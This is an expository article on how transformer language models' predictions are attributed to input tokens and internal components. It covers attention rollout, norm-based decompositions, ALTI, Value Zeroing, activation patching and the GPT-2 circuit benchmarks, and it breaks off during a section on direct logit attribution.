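# Information flow routes and the link between attribution and circuit analysis in European language-model research

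## The transformer as a graph, and two ways of asking what matters in it

An information flow route is a map of the computation inside a language model that led to one prediction. A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Today's leading models are transformers, which run many small operations for every word, and only a fraction of those operations is likely to matter for any given prediction. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) described a way to extract that fraction automatically. The method draws on two bodies of research that had developed largely separately. One, in natural language processing (NLP), measures how much each input word contributes to an output. The other, called mechanistic interpretability, looks for the internal parts of a model that carry out a task.

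### Inside a transformer

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, the 2019 model used in much of this research, has twelve. Each layer contains an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Each block takes these vectors as input, computes a new vector for each position and adds it to the existing one. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel, because it carries information between blocks but does no processing itself.

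Only the attention block carries anything from one position to another. It consists of several attention heads (twelve per layer in GPT-2 small) that run side by side. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of head $h$ at position $i$ as

$$\text{Attn}^{h}_{i}=\sum_{j\le i} a^{h}_{i,j}\,x_j\,W^{h}_{V}W^{h}_{O}$$

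where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. The attention weights $a^{h}_{i,j}$ are positive and sum to one over the current position and all earlier ones. The head computes them by comparing the vector at $i$ with the vector at each $j$. The value matrix $W_V$ selects what to take from $x_j$, and the output matrix $W_O$ converts it into the form in which it enters the stream at $i$. So the weights settle where information comes from, and the two matrices settle what travels. This matters later, because a head can give a token a large attention weight and still add almost nothing, if the matrices turn that token's vector into something close to zero.

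The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry of the result, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome to the stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the last position into logits, the unnormalised scores for every possible next token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

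Since every block works by addition, the logits are a sum with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original token vector. For GPT-2 small that makes 144 heads, 12 feed-forward blocks and the starting vector, or 157 terms. (The model also rescales its vectors at several points. Researchers usually get round this by treating the scale as a constant.)

An undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, points out that the terms of this sum depend on each other, so changing what an early block adds also changes what the later blocks compute, in ways no simple rule predicts. The sum describes one run of the model exactly, but determining what the model would have done with a piece missing requires separate evidence.

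### The computation as a graph

Ferrando and Voita represent a run of the model as a graph, with token representations as nodes and operations as edges. Each token has a node for its starting vector and two more per layer, one after the attention block and one after the feed-forward block. Attention edges run to each position from every earlier position and from itself. A feed-forward edge joins a token's two nodes within each layer, and residual edges carry the previous vector forward unchanged.

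Even a short prompt produces a large graph. The unfinished sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" has fourteen tokens. In GPT-2 small, its graph has 350 nodes and about 15,600 edges if one counts each head's connections separately.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, had already used a simpler graph of this type, with tokens and their later representations as nodes and attention weights on the edges. Circuit researchers tend to use the model's components as nodes instead. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), the nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and an edge joins two of them when the output of one forms part of the input of the other. An attention head is therefore a node in this kind of graph but a set of edges in the first kind. Both describe the same arithmetic,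 but comparing their results requires translating one form into the other.

### Which inputs? Attribution and the argument over attention

According to the history of the field in *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), NLP researchers were publishing analyses of the linguistic structure inside neural models by 2016 and held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018. One of their standing questions was which input tokens a prediction depends on. Answering it requires attribution, which means assigning each input token (or model component) a share in the output.

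For example, in Abnar and Zuidema's test case, a model is given "the key to the cabinets" and has to predict whether the coming verb is singular or plural. The verb should be singular to agree with "key", but the plural "cabinets" could lead to the wrong prediction. One simple attribution method, blank-out, replaces each token in turn with a placeholder for an unknown word and records how far the probability of the correct answer falls. If it falls more for "key" than for "cabinets", "key" gets the larger share of the attribution. Other methods use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as a token's vector changes, and often multiply it by the vector itself.

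Attention weights seemed to provide the same information with less computation, since the model already produces them, one number per token. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether these weights can be trusted as explanations. Most of the models it tested were text classifiers and question-answering systems with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, an older design that processes text word by word.

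They first compared the ranking of words by attention weight with the ranking by gradient, using a rank correlation on which 0 means no agreement and 1 means the same order. The correlation averaged 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. Then they froze the rest of the model and searched for different attention weights that would not change the prediction. In one negative film review, the original weights favoured the word "waste", while an alternative set favoured "was" and the output stayed at 0.01. They argued that the two words cannot both be the one responsible for the prediction.

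Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation result but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. A model learns the parameters that produce its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing the weights with arbitrary numbers for one sentence at a time does not produce an alternative model. They added that attention can offer *an* explanation without being the only one. They also showed that some of the datasets were unsuitable for settling the question. On one set of news articles, a model with equal weights on every word scored 0.960, compared with 0.964 with learned attention.

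Their most interesting test gave fixed attention weights to a much simpler classifier that looks at each word in isolation. On film reviews, the classifier scored 0.905 with weights from the ordinary model, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model they had trained to make the same predictions while attending differently. This is decent evidence that learned attention carries some information about which words matter. On hospital records about anaemia, however, the weights from the two models did equally well.

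By 2020 part of the quarrel was about what people wanted from an explanation. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, observed that most authors wanted to show a developer which input words mattered to a prediction. They argued that there is no reason to prefer attention for this purpose over gradients, blank-out and similar methods, which are designed for it. An attention weight describes a single point in the computation, and by that point the vector at each position may already hold information from other words.

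In a transformer the problem is worse, because attention happens in every layer. Abnar and Zuidema measured this on a six-layer transformer they had trained for the singular-or-plural task. The first layer's attention weights agreed fairly well with blank-out scores, with an average correlation of 0.69. From the second layer up, the average was between −0.11 and 0.29. Results varied widely from sentence to sentence, but raw attention in the upper layers was a poor guide to which input words mattered.

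Some researchers took Bastings and Filippova's advice, while others tried to build a better measure of what passes between tokens at each layer, a process they call context mixing. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) introduced ALTI, and *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced Value Zeroing. Both measures come up again later.

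### Which components? Patching and circuits

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" while working on image models at OpenAI. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, the attribution techniques that then dominated computer vision. When he and others turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers were already pursuing much the same goals. For some years the two groups published in different places and often missed each other's work.

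The main tool of circuit research illustrates the overlap. Activation patching tests a component by changing it. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt and notes the output, then runs it on a second prompt, the counterfactual input, and saves the value that one component computes there. In a third run, on the first prompt again, the experimenter overwrites that component's value with the saved one and lets the rest of the model carry on. If $f(x)$ is the output on the original prompt, $\tilde{x}$ the counterfactual input and $f^c$ the value at component $c$, the effect is

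$$f(x)-f\big(x \mid \text{do}(f^{c}(x)=f^{c}(\tilde{x}))\big)$$

where "do" marks the forced replacement. In the Primer, Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with a single feed-forward output: carried over from the second run, it flips the model's answer from "Italy" to "France". Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the first uses on neural networks to two 2020 papers, one by Jesse Vig and colleagues and one by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. The second of these appeared at BlackboxNLP.

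Some experimenters use an average over many counterfactual inputs as the replacement value, rather than a value from a single prompt, and others use zeros. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explain in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the model may rely on a component's usual average. They got noisy results with zeros, so they used averages.

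Ordinary patching also lets a change spread to everything downstream. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which sends the replacement value only along chosen connections. An experimenter can then test whether a head acts on the logits directly or through another head.

The aim is to find a circuit, which Wang and colleagues define as a subgraph of the model's computation that is responsible for some behaviour. They test a candidate by replacing everything outside it with averages and checking whether the behaviour remains. A very small example is an induction head working with an earlier head to continue a repeated pattern. After "A B A B A", they make "B" the likely next token because "B" followed "A" before.

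### The two test tasks

Two circuits in GPT-2 small became the standard benchmarks for later methods. The first performs indirect object identification. Given a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found that the model scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 logits on average. Their counterfactual inputs keep the sentence pattern but use three unrelated names, so no name is repeated and there is no clear right answer.

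The circuit they found has 26 attention heads, and its core works in three steps. The first group of heads detects that "John" has occurred before. The second passes this information to the last position, where it steers attention away from "John". The third group, the name mover heads, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output. The circuit also has backup heads that take over the copying when the experimenter disables the name movers. Researchers call this self-repair, and it complicates any method that judges a component by removing it.

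Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. This is lower than 99.3%, probably because the scoring was stricter and "Mary" had to score higher than every other token, not just "John".

The second task is greater-than. Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. They scored the model by adding the probabilities of the valid years and subtracting those of the invalid ones. It averaged 81.7%. Their counterfactual input changes the starting year to end in "01", so nearly every ending becomes valid.

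In the circuit Hanna and colleagues identified, attention heads bring the starting year to the end of the sentence, and feed-forward blocks in the last four layers raise the probability of later years. They then fed the "01" sentence to the whole model except along the circuit's connections. The score was still 72.7%, which they give as 89.5% of the original. When they fed the "01" sentence only to the circuit, the score dropped to −36.6%.

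### Who worked where

Javier Ferrando, Gerard Gállego and Marta Costa-jussà developed ALTI at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona. Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema worked at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation. Michael Hanna was also based there when he studied the greater-than task in a programme run by Redwood Research, the organisation behind the indirect object circuit, so he had early ties to both attribution and circuit research. He later worked on circuit-finding methods with Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov.

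Elena Voita had come to the subject through machine translation. In 2019 she and co-authors including Ivan Titov showed that a translation model depends mostly on a few specialised attention heads. By the time of the routes paper she was at Meta AI, where Ferrando wrote it with her during an internship. Ferrando wrote the Primer with Gabriele Sarti and Arianna Bisazza of the University of Groningen, and with Costa-jussà, who had by then joined FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory.

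## Context mixing: how much one token's representation draws on another's

When a transformer processes "the key to the cabinets", the vector at "cabinets" initially represents that word alone. The first attention block adds information from "the", "key" and "to", and later blocks add more. This process, in which a token's representation takes in information from other tokens at each layer, is called context mixing. Measuring it gives a square table for each layer, where the entry $c_{i,j}$ is the share of the new vector at position $i$ that comes from token $j$'s vector. Researchers usually scale each row to sum to one.

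Researchers developed most of these measures on BERT, a model Google released in 2018. BERT is an encoder, so every token can attend to every other token, whereas tokens in a decoder such as GPT-2 can't attend to later ones. BERT was trained to predict words hidden behind a mask token. It also uses a classification token at the start of each text and a separator token at the end of each passage. To classify film reviews, for example, developers attach a small classifier to the classification token's final vector and fine-tune the model by training it further. Attribution for such a model means reading the classification token's row of the table, or the mask token's row if the task is to fill in a missing word.

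### Rollout and attention flow

The simplest table contains the attention weights, averaged over the heads of a layer. It covers only one layer and omits the residual connection, which carries each token's previous vector forward. Abnar and Zuidema designed attention rollout to address both limitations.

They began with the residual connection. If $A$ is the averaged matrix of attention weights and $X$ holds the token vectors, and if one ignores the value and output matrices, a block computes $X + AX = (A+I)X$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Every row of $A+I$ sums to two, so they halved it:

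$$\hat{A}=0.5A+0.5I$$

The equal split between attention and residual connection thus comes from rescaling the rows. Nobody had measured it.

Rollout then multiplies these matrices from the top layer down to the first:

$$R^{l}=\hat{A}^{l}\,\hat{A}^{l-1}\cdots\hat{A}^{1}$$

The product of the layers' mixing matrices adds up all the paths by which a token can reach a later position. For example, suppose position 3 takes 0.1 of its representation from token 1 in the first layer and 0.2 from position 1 in the second, and the rest from itself each time. If position 1 has drawn only on itself, token 1's share of position 3 after two layers is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.28$.

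Attention flow, their second method, treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, and a standard maximum-flow algorithm computes how much could pass between a late position and each input token. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that the computation required grows with the fourth power of the text's length, compared with the square for rollout. Ferrando and colleagues note in the Primer that researchers seldom use attention flow for this reason.

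Both methods clearly improved on raw attention, but mostly in one small model trained for one task, the singular-or-plural model described earlier. In its top layer, the average rank correlation with blank-out scores was 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for attention flow, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. The gain nearly vanished on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT fine-tuned to classify film reviews, where the top-layer correlations with gradient scores were 0.13 for rollout, 0.14 for flow and 0.09 for raw attention.

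Rollout also assumes that a position passes on its contents in proportion to their shares. Suppose 90% of the vector at "cabinets" comes from "cabinets" and 10% from "key". Rollout then attributes a tenth of whatever a later head takes from that position to "key". But the head's value matrix may pick out only the part that came from "key". Every method that multiplies tables of shares has this problem, including most of those below.

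Rollout is still used. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies the half-and-half formula to image models. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) analyses rollout's mathematical structure, using "information flow" to mean flow under the rollout approximation rather than the exact evolution of the model's vectors.

### Counting the length of the vectors

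An attention weight multiplies a vector, so its effect depends on the size of that vector. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed measuring the size of the weighted vector. If $f(x_j)=x_jW_VW_O$ is the vector that a head computes from token $j$, and $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight, the score is the Euclidean norm $\lVert a_{i,j}f(x_j)\rVert$.

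Earlier work on BERT had found that many heads put very large weights on the separator token, although changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explained this by running BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. They found that weight and vector length largely cancel for this token, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so the heads take almost nothing from it. This fits an earlier guess that attending to the separator lets a head add almost nothing when there is no useful information to fetch.

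Common words showed a similar pattern. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors (a correlation of 0.75), but attention weights had almost no relation to rarity (0.06). The weights alone therefore don't show that BERT reduces the contribution of common words like "the".

Most tests of these measures compare one method with another, but machine translation allows an independent check because people have marked by hand which German and English words correspond. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a translation model and inferred these word pairs from its attention. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with norms. Two dedicated alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

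### Splitting the attention block

The 2020 score still left out the residual connection and layer normalisation, the rescaling step that follows each block in BERT. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) accounts for both by writing the output of the whole attention block as a sum of vectors, one per input token. ALTI and several later methods build on this result.

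The block's output at position $i$ is

$$y_i=\text{LN}\Big(x_i+\sum_{h}\sum_{j}a^{h}_{i,j}\,x_jW^{h}_{V}W^{h}_{O}\Big)$$

Everything inside the brackets is already a sum over tokens, so only the normalisation stands in the way. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds a learned constant. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by fixed numbers are both linear, so a single matrix $L$ can do both. Dividing by $\sigma$ is not linear, because $\sigma$ depends on the whole sum. But on any particular run it has a particular value, $\sigma_i$. With that number held fixed, the normalisation distributes over the sum:

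$$y_i=\sum_j T_i(x_j)+\text{constant}$$

$$T_i(x_j)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\Big(\sum_h a^{h}_{i,j}\,x_jW^{h}_{V}W^{h}_{O}+[i=j]\,x_i\Big)L$$

The bracket $[i=j]$ equals one for the token's own position and zero elsewhere, so the residual vector counts towards the token's own share. The constant contains the learned biases, which are not assigned to any token.

The equation holds exactly for the run being analyzed, but it treats the attention weights $a^{h}_{i,j}$ as given, just like $\sigma_i$, even though the model computed them from the same token vectors. A token can also matter by raising the attention weight on itself or shifting attention to other tokens, and $T_i(x_j)$ measures only what the token contributes once the weights are fixed. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that gradient methods avoid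 these simplifications but instead explain how the output responds to small changes.

Kobayashi and colleagues used the decomposition to ask how much mixing actually happens. Their mixing ratio divides the length of everything that comes from other tokens by that length plus the length of what comes from the token itself. The averages on Wikipedia text depend heavily on what one counts:

| What the measure counts | BERT | RoBERTa |
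|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Vector norms, attention only | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with half assigned to the residual (as in rollout) | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector norms, with the actual residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Vector norms, with residual and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

By the most complete measure, about four-fifths of a token's new vector comes from the token itself. The attention output is small compared with the residual vector because the value and output matrices tend to shrink what passes through them, and because the largest attention weights often fall on short vectors, such as those of the separator token. The share from other tokens was 37% in the smallest BERT model and 15% in the largest. It rose to between 19% and 30% for mask tokens in the middle and upper layers, which makes sense because BERT has to fill these in from context.

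The error in the half-and-half assumption compounds over layers. If a position keeps half of its vector at each of twelve layers, about 0.02% of the original token reaches the top by the direct path, compared with about 8% if it keeps 81% at each layer.

BERT can still use a lot of context when this ratio is low. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, which introduced Value Zeroing, argues that the residual vector dominates the ratio, and that above the first layer this vector already contains information from other tokens. This objection seems right. A low ratio shows that mixing is gradual, but over twelve layers it can still replace most of a token's initial representation.

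Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, combined the norm-based scores with rollout and tested the effect of each component. They compared the results with gradient scores on a BERT model fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The correlation was 0.48 when they assumed the residual connection contributed half, and 0.73 when they used its actual contribution. Including the normalisation after the attention block lowered the correlation to −0.21, but also including the one after the feed-forward block raised it to 0.77.

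The improvement from measuring the residual is unsurprising. The swing from 0.73 to −0.21 and back is more worrying, since one rescaling step should not reverse a sound measure's ranking of the input words. The likely cause is that each normalisation greatly enlarges or shrinks a few entries of the vector, and the Euclidean norm squares every entry, so those few can determine the result.

### ALTI: closeness to the sum

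In the ALTI paper, Ferrando and colleagues kept the decomposition and changed how to turn its vectors into shares. They asked how close each $T_i(x_j)$ lies to the output $y_i$, rather than how long it is. First they computed the distance

$$d_{i,j}=\lVert y_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1$$

where the L1 norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. They then converted distances into shares:

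$$c_{i,j}=\frac{\max(0,\;\lVert y_i\rVert_1-d_{i,j})}{\sum_k \max(0,\;\lVert y_i\rVert_1-d_{i,k})}$$

Before scaling, a vector identical to the output scores $\lVert y_i\rVert_1$. The zero vector scores 0, as does any vector further from the output than the zero vector is. ALTI multiplies the resulting tables across layers, as rollout does, but it doesn't need to assume that the residual connection contributes half, because $T_i(x_i)$ already includes that connection.

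They gave two reasons for using the L1 distance rather than a norm. First, the output vectors of different tokens all point roughly the same way, but the transformed vectors $T_i(x_j)$ vary much more in direction, especially in the early layers. A norm measures only length, so it cannot distinguish a transformed vector that points along the output from one of the same length that does not. Second, some vector entries are oversized, and distances based on squares give them far too much influence. The L1 distance gives them less because it does not square the differences.

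As a made-up example, suppose the output is the sum of $z_1=(3,0)$ and $z_2=(0,1)$, which is $(3,1)$, with an L1 norm of 4. The L1 distance to the sum is 1 from $z_1$ and 3 from $z_2$. Subtracting these distances from 4 gives scores of 3 and 1, so the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. Shares based on the Euclidean lengths of $z_1$ and $z_2$ would be the same.

Now take $z_1=(3,0)$, $z_2=(-2.5,0)$ and $z_3=(0.5,1)$. Their sum is $(1,1)$, with a norm of 2, and the distances are 3, 4.5 and 0.5. Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ are further away than 2, so they get nothing:

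| Vector | Share by Euclidean length | Share by ALTI | Change in the sum if removed (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1=(3,0)$ | 0.45 | 0 | 3 |
| $z_2=(-2.5,0)$ | 0.38 | 0 | 2.5 |
| $z_3=(0.5,1)$ | 0.17 | 1 | 1.5 |

ALTI gives $z_3$ the whole share, although removing it would change the sum least and removing $z_1$ would change it most.

The formula compares each vector with the output one coordinate at a time. If the vector's entry has the same sign as the output's entry and is no larger in magnitude, it adds its full size to the score. If it has the opposite sign, it subtracts its full size. If it has the same sign but is larger, it adds less as it grows, and it starts to subtract once it is more than twice the output's entry. The formula then sums the results across all coordinates and replaces a negative total with zero.

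ALTI can therefore assign a share of zero to a component that suppresses what another has written, however strong its effect, and also to the component it corrects. Suppose one attended token pushes a vector strongly towards a plural verb and another pushes it most of the way back. These two tokens shape the outcome more than anything else does, but ALTI may assign both a share of zero. They lose credit because their large contributions cancel, not because one suppresses the other. A vector that lowers some quantity gets full credit if nothing pushed the other way, because the final sum is then low in that quantity too.

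Whether this is a fault depends on the question being asked. ALTI measures which inputs the result resembles, while patching experiments test how the result would have differed without them. ALTI's formula can also leave the shares undefined. For example, if the terms are the single numbers 3 and −2, both score zero. This should be rare in a real model, since the residual vector usually makes up most of the output.

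### Deletion and robustness tests

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by deleting words. Both of their scores use the model's probability for the class it originally predicted. Comprehensiveness is the drop in this probability when one removes the tokens that a method ranks highest. A large drop suggests that the method found words the model needed. Sufficiency is the drop when one keeps only those tokens and removes everything else, so here a small number is better. In symbols, with $r_k$ for the top $k$% of tokens and $B=\{0,5,10,20,50\}$,

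$$\text{Comprehensiveness}=\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k\in B}\big(f(x)-f(x\setminus r_k)\big)$$

$$\text{Sufficiency}=\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k\in B}\big(f(x)-f(r_k)\big)$$

Comprehensiveness has a maximum of about 0.67, reached when the predicted probability falls from 1 to 0 at every level that removes tokens. The score sums the falls at five levels and divides by six, and one of those levels removes 0% of the tokens, so it adds nothing to the sum.

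For BERT on SST-2, ALTI scored 0.317 on comprehensiveness. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one, was the best gradient method at 0.223. GlobEnc scored 0.174 and plain rollout 0.074. ALTI also had the best sufficiency score (0.044, where lower is better), and rollout had the worst (0.270). Across all the models and datasets, which included long restaurant and film reviews, ALTI beat integrated gradients by an average of 58% in comprehensiveness and 38% in sufficiency.

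They also tested the method's components separately. Norm-based scores combined with rollout had a comprehensiveness of 0.134 in this setting. Replacing length with distance to the output, while keeping the Euclidean norm, raised it to 0.300, and switching to L1 raised it to 0.317. Most of the gain therefore came from measuring distance to the output. On RoBERTa, L1 mattered more, raising the score from 0.230 to 0.269. Adding the second normalisation, which had made a large difference to GlobEnc, had a negligible effect on ALTI.

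These results are good evidence that ALTI with rollout can pick out the words a classifier depends on. ALTI's lead held across three models and four datasets, so it seems unlikely to come from a flaw in the test. One possible flaw is that deleting words produces odd sentences, which a model may process differently from normal ones. The deletion tests cannot check the table for any single layer, because they use only the product over all layers.

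To test robustness, they fine-tuned ten BERT models on SST-2, differing only in their random starting weights. Models trained this way agree on nearly all sentences, so one might expect a good method to explain them similarly. For every pair of models, they compared the top quarter of tokens using Jaccard similarity (the number of tokens in both sets, divided by the number in either) and compared the full rankings. ALTI's explanations were more alike than those of the gradient methods on both measures, which they showed by plotting the distributions.

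This test is weaker evidence than the deletion results. A method that always picked the longest words, regardless of the model, would score perfectly on it. Two models can also reach the same answer by different internal means, and a method that traces those means should then give different results.

### Value Zeroing: removing one token's contribution

All the measures so far leave out the feed-forward block, which holds most of a layer's parameters and can change a vector considerably. GlobEnc includes the normalisation after the block but not the block's output, because a non-linear step makes it impossible to split that output exactly by token. In 2023 Hosein Mohebbi and colleagues avoided this problem by running the layer again instead of decomposing it.

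Value Zeroing measures token $j$'s contribution one layer at a time. It sets the token's value vector to zero in every head and recomputes the layer's output, including the feed-forward block. The score for position $i$ is the cosine distance between the original and new output vectors, which measures the change in direction. The queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights, do not change. The residual connection also stays intact, so token $j$ keeps its own representation and loses only its contribution to the other tokens.

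This is an intervention, like activation patching with zeros, but it is confined to one layer, and its effect is measured on a token's representation instead of the model's output. In the Primer, Ferrando and colleagues list it among the zero interventions. The objection that zero is an arbitrary value applies here too.

Value Zeroing would give a third ranking of the three vectors in the second worked example, different from those of the other two measures, though all three measures are reasonable. If we treat the vectors as value contributions and ignore the feed-forward block, the shares are about 0.76 for $z_1$, 0.07 for $z_2$ and 0.17 for $z_3$. Removing $z_1$ changes the sum from $(1,1)$ to $(-2,1)$, a turn of about 108 degrees. Removing $z_2$ mostly makes the vector longer, and cosine distance does not depend on length.

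The Value Zeroing paper compares the measures on real text, using sentences in which a single word determines the correct form of another. It takes 4,276 examples from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", it masks "do". Only the cue word "pictures" determines that the verb should be "do" rather than "does". BERT chose the right form 96% of the time, and 99% after fine-tuning on half of the examples. A model this accurate must be using the cue, so a good measure should assign the cue word a large share in the mask token's vector.

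Raw attention did worse than random scores at every layer. Adding vector norms helped a lot, but also adding the residual and the first normalisation made it look as if BERT could not use the cue at all. In every layer, Value Zeroing gave the cue words a larger share than the other context-mixing measures did. ALTI and GlobEnc did poorly when applied to individual layers without rollout.

Two further comparisons put numbers on this. In the first, the authors trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read singular or plural from the mask token's vector at each layer. They expected the probe to do better at layers where the cue has a larger share. The second compared each method's scores, after rollout over all layers, with blank-out scores. These are the rank correlations:

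| Method | Probe, before fine-tuning | Probe, after | Blank-out, before | Blank-out, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Vector norms, attention only | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| ALTI (without rollout for the probe) | −0.01 | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value Zeroing ranked first in both comparisons, but the probe correlations are based on only twelve layers, and the 0.31 correlation with blank-out is modest. ALTI's result without rollout is more relevant to information flow routes, which use ALTI's score layer by layer.

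Part of that poor result may come from the design of the test. ALTI counts the residual connection, so the mask token's own vector takes most of the share at each layer and leaves little for the cue. Value Zeroing avoids this because it never removes the residual. The norm-based scores are consistent with this explanation, since their correlation with the probe before fine-tuning was 0.52 without the residual and −0.35 with it. The Value Zeroing paper instead attributes ALTI's result to its stopping before the feed-forward block. Both explanations could be true. ALTI's success in the deletion tests does not show that its table for any one layer is accurate.

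### From encoders to decoders

Nearly all of this evidence comes from BERT and its relatives, while today's language models are decoders. The decomposition is easy to adapt mathematically. Modern models normalise a vector before each block instead of after it, so each source token has its own fixed scale and the residual vector enters the sum unscaled, but the result is still one vector per token. Existing software is harder to adapt. Arras and colleagues extended ALTI-Logit, a later method built on ALTI, to the Llama family of decoders, but decided against extending it to BERT because BERT's different placement of normalisation would have required a substantial redesign.

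Rollout does worse, because in a decoder the first token can attend only to itself. At each layer, later positions pass some of their credit to the first token, where it stays. Suppose a text has two tokens and the second always splits its attention equally between both. Under the half-and-half rule, the second token keeps 75% of its own share at each layer, so after twelve layers about 97% of the credit has gone to the first token, although attention never favoured it. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias and advised correcting for the number of tokens each position can see. Measuring the residual, as ALTI does, slows the drift but doesn't remove it.

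*AtMan* (2023) tested rollout on a generative decoder. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, rollout scored 23.1 for average precision in finding the relevant text, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method. On images, rollout assigned most of the credit to the last two patches, possibly because the decoder restricts which tokens can attend to which.

Value Zeroing has a more encouraging record. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024) applied it to BERT and GPT-2, using Wikipedia biographies with two to six cues, which are words that reveal the subject's gender. The models had to predict a later "he" or "she". The first cue contributed most to the representation used for the prediction in BERT, and the last cue contributed most in GPT-2. Vector norms showed the same pattern, while raw attention and rollout showed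 no clear pattern.

They then checked the result by patching: they rewrote each biography with the genders reversed, replaced one cue's value vector with its counterpart from the rewritten text, and measured how far the probability of the right pronoun fell. This again pointed to early cues in BERT and late ones in GPT-2. Mohebbi helped invent Value Zeroing, so the test was not independent of the method's creators, but agreement with an intervention's effect on the output is stronger support than agreement between two context-mixing scores. The difference between the models also shows that a measure can work on decoders even when findings from masked models don't apply to them. Kobayashi and colleagues tested only masked models, so their figure of about 19% mixing per layer may not hold for GPT-2 either.

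ALTI also has a limitation in decoders, which choose among tens of thousands of possible next tokens. It measures each input token's share in the final vector but leaves out the step that turns this vector into scores, so the shares are the same for every candidate next token. This matters little for a two-way sentiment classifier, but it means ALTI cannot explain why a model scores "is" above "are" after "the key to the cabinets".

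## Attribution to a predicted word: why this word and not that one

Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that ALTI cannot explain why a model predicts a particular word. Part of the contribution of "key" to the final vector may raise the scores of all verbs equally, and only the rest may favour "is" over "are". Explaining the choice requires a method that traces contributions to the predicted word's score.

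### From vectors to logits

The unembedding matrix $U$, which produces the logits, has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The logit of token $w$ is the dot product of the final vector with the column $U_w$, so a component's contribution to that logit is the dot product of the component's output with $U_w$. Circuit researchers call this direct logit attribution.

Here is a made-up example with two-dimensional vectors. The column for "is" is $(2,1)$, the column for "are" is $(2,-1)$, and three components write to the stream:

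| Component | Output | Added to "is" | Added to "are" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B | (0.5, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | (0, −0.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Total | (3.5, 0.5) | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1 |

Component A supplies 80% of the logit for "is" but has no effect on the choice between the two verbs. It might promote verbs in general. Component B raises the singular verb's logit relative to the plural's, and C lowers it.

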